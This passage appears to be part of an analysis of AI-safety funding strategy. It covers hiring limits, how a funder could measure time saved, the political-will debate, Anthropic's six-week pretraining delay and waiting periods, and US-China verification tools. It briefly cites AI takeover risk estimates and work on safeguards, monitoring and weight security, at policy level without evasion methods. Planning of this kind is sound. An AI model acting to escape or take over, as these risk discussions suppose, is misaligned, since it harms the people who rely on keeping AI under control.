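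The number of experienced people limits how fast an organisation can grow. Suppose a new security group has four experienced engineers, each of whom can supervise two recruits, and a recruit needs a year before supervising anyone else. The group can have 12 staff in its first year and 36 in its second. If a funder gives it enough money for 40 people on the first day, the group can either leave most of the money in the bank or hire 36 recruits at once, nine for each engineer. If it hires them all, the recruits will make mistakes that the engineers have no time to catch, and in security a hidden mistake may be worse than a late finish.

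Hiring experienced people from similar organisations avoids the training but, as with Resolution, can slow the work they leave. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for higher salaries to compete for talent. Higher salaries can bring new people into the field if they attract staff from technology companies.

Nobody yet knows how well very large grants work in this field. Coefficient Giving made most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks in 2026. It doesn't think every organisation should grow.

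### How a funder could measure time saved

A funder could learn much more by recording, before each decision, forecasts of when the project would reach a milestone with and without the grant. The milestone needs to be one that an outsider can check, such as "testers have failed to extract a key from the module".

The funder can test only one of those two forecasts for each project, so it also has to follow the projects it turns down. Suppose it expected ten rejected projects and ten funded ones to take 24 months each without its money. The rejected projects took 30 months on average, and the funded ones took 20. If the funder was equally optimistic about both groups, the funded projects would have taken 30 months without its money, so the grants saved ten months rather than the four implied by its forecast.

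That correction assumes the two groups were alike, which is unlikely because funders try to pick the better teams. A good team might have finished in 20 months anyway. Comparing only proposals that narrowly passed or narrowly failed reduces the problem. Drawing lots among the borderline proposals nearly removes it, but the grantmaker will occasionally turn down a project it slightly preferred.

If finish dates typically vary by a year in either direction and grants save six months, a lottery would need about 63 funded and 63 unfunded projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few funders see that many similar proposals, but several could pool their records. Some rejected projects will never finish, so comparing the share that finish by a set date is safer than comparing average times.

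Applicants shouldn't supply the forecast of what would happen without the grant, since they gain by making the outlook seem hopeless. Independent forecasters could supply it instead, and the funder could keep their answers sealed until the project ends. Wherever possible, the milestone should also be use rather than completion, because a device delivered on time doesn't make anyone safer if nobody uses it.

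### Measures that exist but that nobody uses

The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that funders have misjudged the bottleneck. Its main evidence is that good safety practices already exist but go unused. It says companies and governments don't apply them because too few powerful people believe the danger is real. Its author, whose think tank would gain if funders agreed, asks readers to discount the argument accordingly.

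The essay cites SaferAI's ratings of how well developers manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%. A company that adopted every best practice in the industry would have scored 59%. Anthropic could therefore have gained 24 points by copying its rivals, which supports the argument. But the remaining 41 points would have required practices that no rated company had adopted. Some of those may exist on paper, while others may still have to be built.

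Another example is filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous requests. Anthropic published a method for building them, which it calls constitutional classifiers, but more than a year later there was still no ready-made library that other companies could use, so each safety team had to rebuild the method itself. The essay treats this as a failure of coordination, but it is also unfinished engineering, and a funder could pay a few programmers to finish it without having to persuade any politicians.

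The disagreement is easier to settle for one measure at a time. A measure comes into use when

date in use = max(date it works, date someone decides to use it) + rollout.

Suppose a device will work in 2029, governments will decide to require it in 2031, and installing it takes a year, so it comes into use in 2032. Finishing the engineering a year sooner changes nothing. Making the decision a year sooner saves a year, but making it three years sooner saves only two, because the device won't work until 2029. DNA screening resembles this case, since the technology exists but the mandate doesn't. SL5 is closer to the opposite case, because a developer that decided to adopt it tomorrow couldn't yet install a complete version.

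The reply to the essay is that policymakers can adopt only measures that exist. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, reports that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that Anthropic endorsed the letter and that its chief executive signed it. The signatories evidently thought the tools still needed work. According to the essay, basic ways of verifying an agreement are already good enough to start with.

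One commenter raised Milton Friedman's view that plans become useful after a crisis, when politicians use whatever ideas are available. The author partly agreed, but replied that officials pick up plans that already have advocates and come from people they trust. He also said his own think tank had been too slow to use the attention that Claude Mythos Preview attracted. His experience supports having both the plan and the relationships ready beforehand, and each takes time to develop.

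It is even harder to tell whether money shortens the political wait than the technical one. By the essay's count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, and the number had been doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, all 535 members would have done so in less than two years. But the author counted only about three members who push for safety even when it is somewhat against their own interests, and nobody knows how much of the growth came from advocates rather than from the news. In Canada, one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded a cross-party group of MPs to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings followed. That is impressive for one person, but a hearing is still several steps away from a rule.

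The potential gain is large if the political argument is right. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world keeps trying as little as it does now, and at 7% under a strong international agreement. He later raised his estimate for the agreement scenario to 19%. These are one expert's rough guesses, and part of the benefit comes from slowing AI down rather than from getting safety measures ready sooner.

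### Slowing AI instead

A company or a government can push back the date by which a measure is needed, instead of getting the measure ready sooner. For any one measure, a month's delay helps as much as a month saved on the work. But a general slowdown in AI development would give more time to everyone working on these measures, whereas a grant usually speeds up only one. A slowdown would also postpone the benefits of better AI, and it works only if the companies that matter take part.

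On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says the main reasons are to better secure the model's weights and to improve alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

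The day after the announcement, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one training run while continuing the rest of its research and development (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Researchers can keep improving their methods, so the model they start in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than this estimate.

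The project expects more from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

| Policy | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
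| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every small improvement in a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found similar delays for superintelligence: 37 days with the shorter wait and 126 days with a 60-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not an independent check. The delays are modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

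Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make hardly any difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

The value of the delay also depends on which measure a funder has in mind. Thieves can't steal a model before it is trained, so the staff who guard the weights of Anthropic's next model may gain the full six weeks. A hospital preparing for attackers with better hacking tools gains a few days at most, and perhaps nothing if the attackers use another company's model.

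Anthropic is using the six-week delay to speed up safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If the 100 stay for a year, they will supply more labour than the 40 to 60 full-time jobs Chaver counted across her shortlist of neglected security problems, though spread over different work. The transfer may therefore matter more than the delay itself.

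Outsiders can't confirm how long the delay is. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The post's author still believes the company delayed something, because in an October filing it told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A developer could answer the criticism by giving its planned dates to an independent auditor in advance, much as a funder could record its forecasts.

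### When speeding up and slowing down add to each other

If a grant brings a measure forward by *a* and a slowdown delays the need date by *d*, the chance of being on time is P(*D* − *a* ≤ *N* + *d*). The two gains add up, so together they can get a measure ready in time when neither would be enough alone. The table again uses the measure due in 2031, with possible need dates at the start of 2028, 2030 and 2033.

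| | Chance of being on time | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 1.3 years |
| Grant that saves nine months | 0.3 | 0.78 years |
| Slowdown of four months | 0.3 | 1.07 years |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.58 years |

With the grant alone, the measure is ready in the spring of 2030, just after the need date that year. With the slowdown alone, the need date moves to May 2030, still well before the measure is due in 2031. With both, the measure is ready a month before the need date.

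The savings don't add together when the measure depends on better AI. If engineers are waiting for a model that can rewrite billions of lines of code, a four-month slowdown may delay their work by four months too, leaving the gap unchanged. A slowdown helps most with steps that AI barely affects, such as making chips, putting up buildings and vetting staff. It helps only if people keep working on those steps, so a funder who eased off because AI had slowed down would lose the benefit.

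A slowdown by one country may not delay the need date much if others carry on. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore also slow China somewhat, and the article concludes that the United States could keep its lead more easily than many people think. But Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China.

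The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Even a measure due in 2035 would then arrive before superintelligence, though not before the dangers that weaker AI already poses. The project's scenario depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. Each side would want to check that the other was complying, which requires ways to verify what large datacentres are computing. Chaver found only 20 to 30 people working on that problem. If the tools take three years to develop, a team that starts in January 2027 will finish in early 2030, after the agreement is due.
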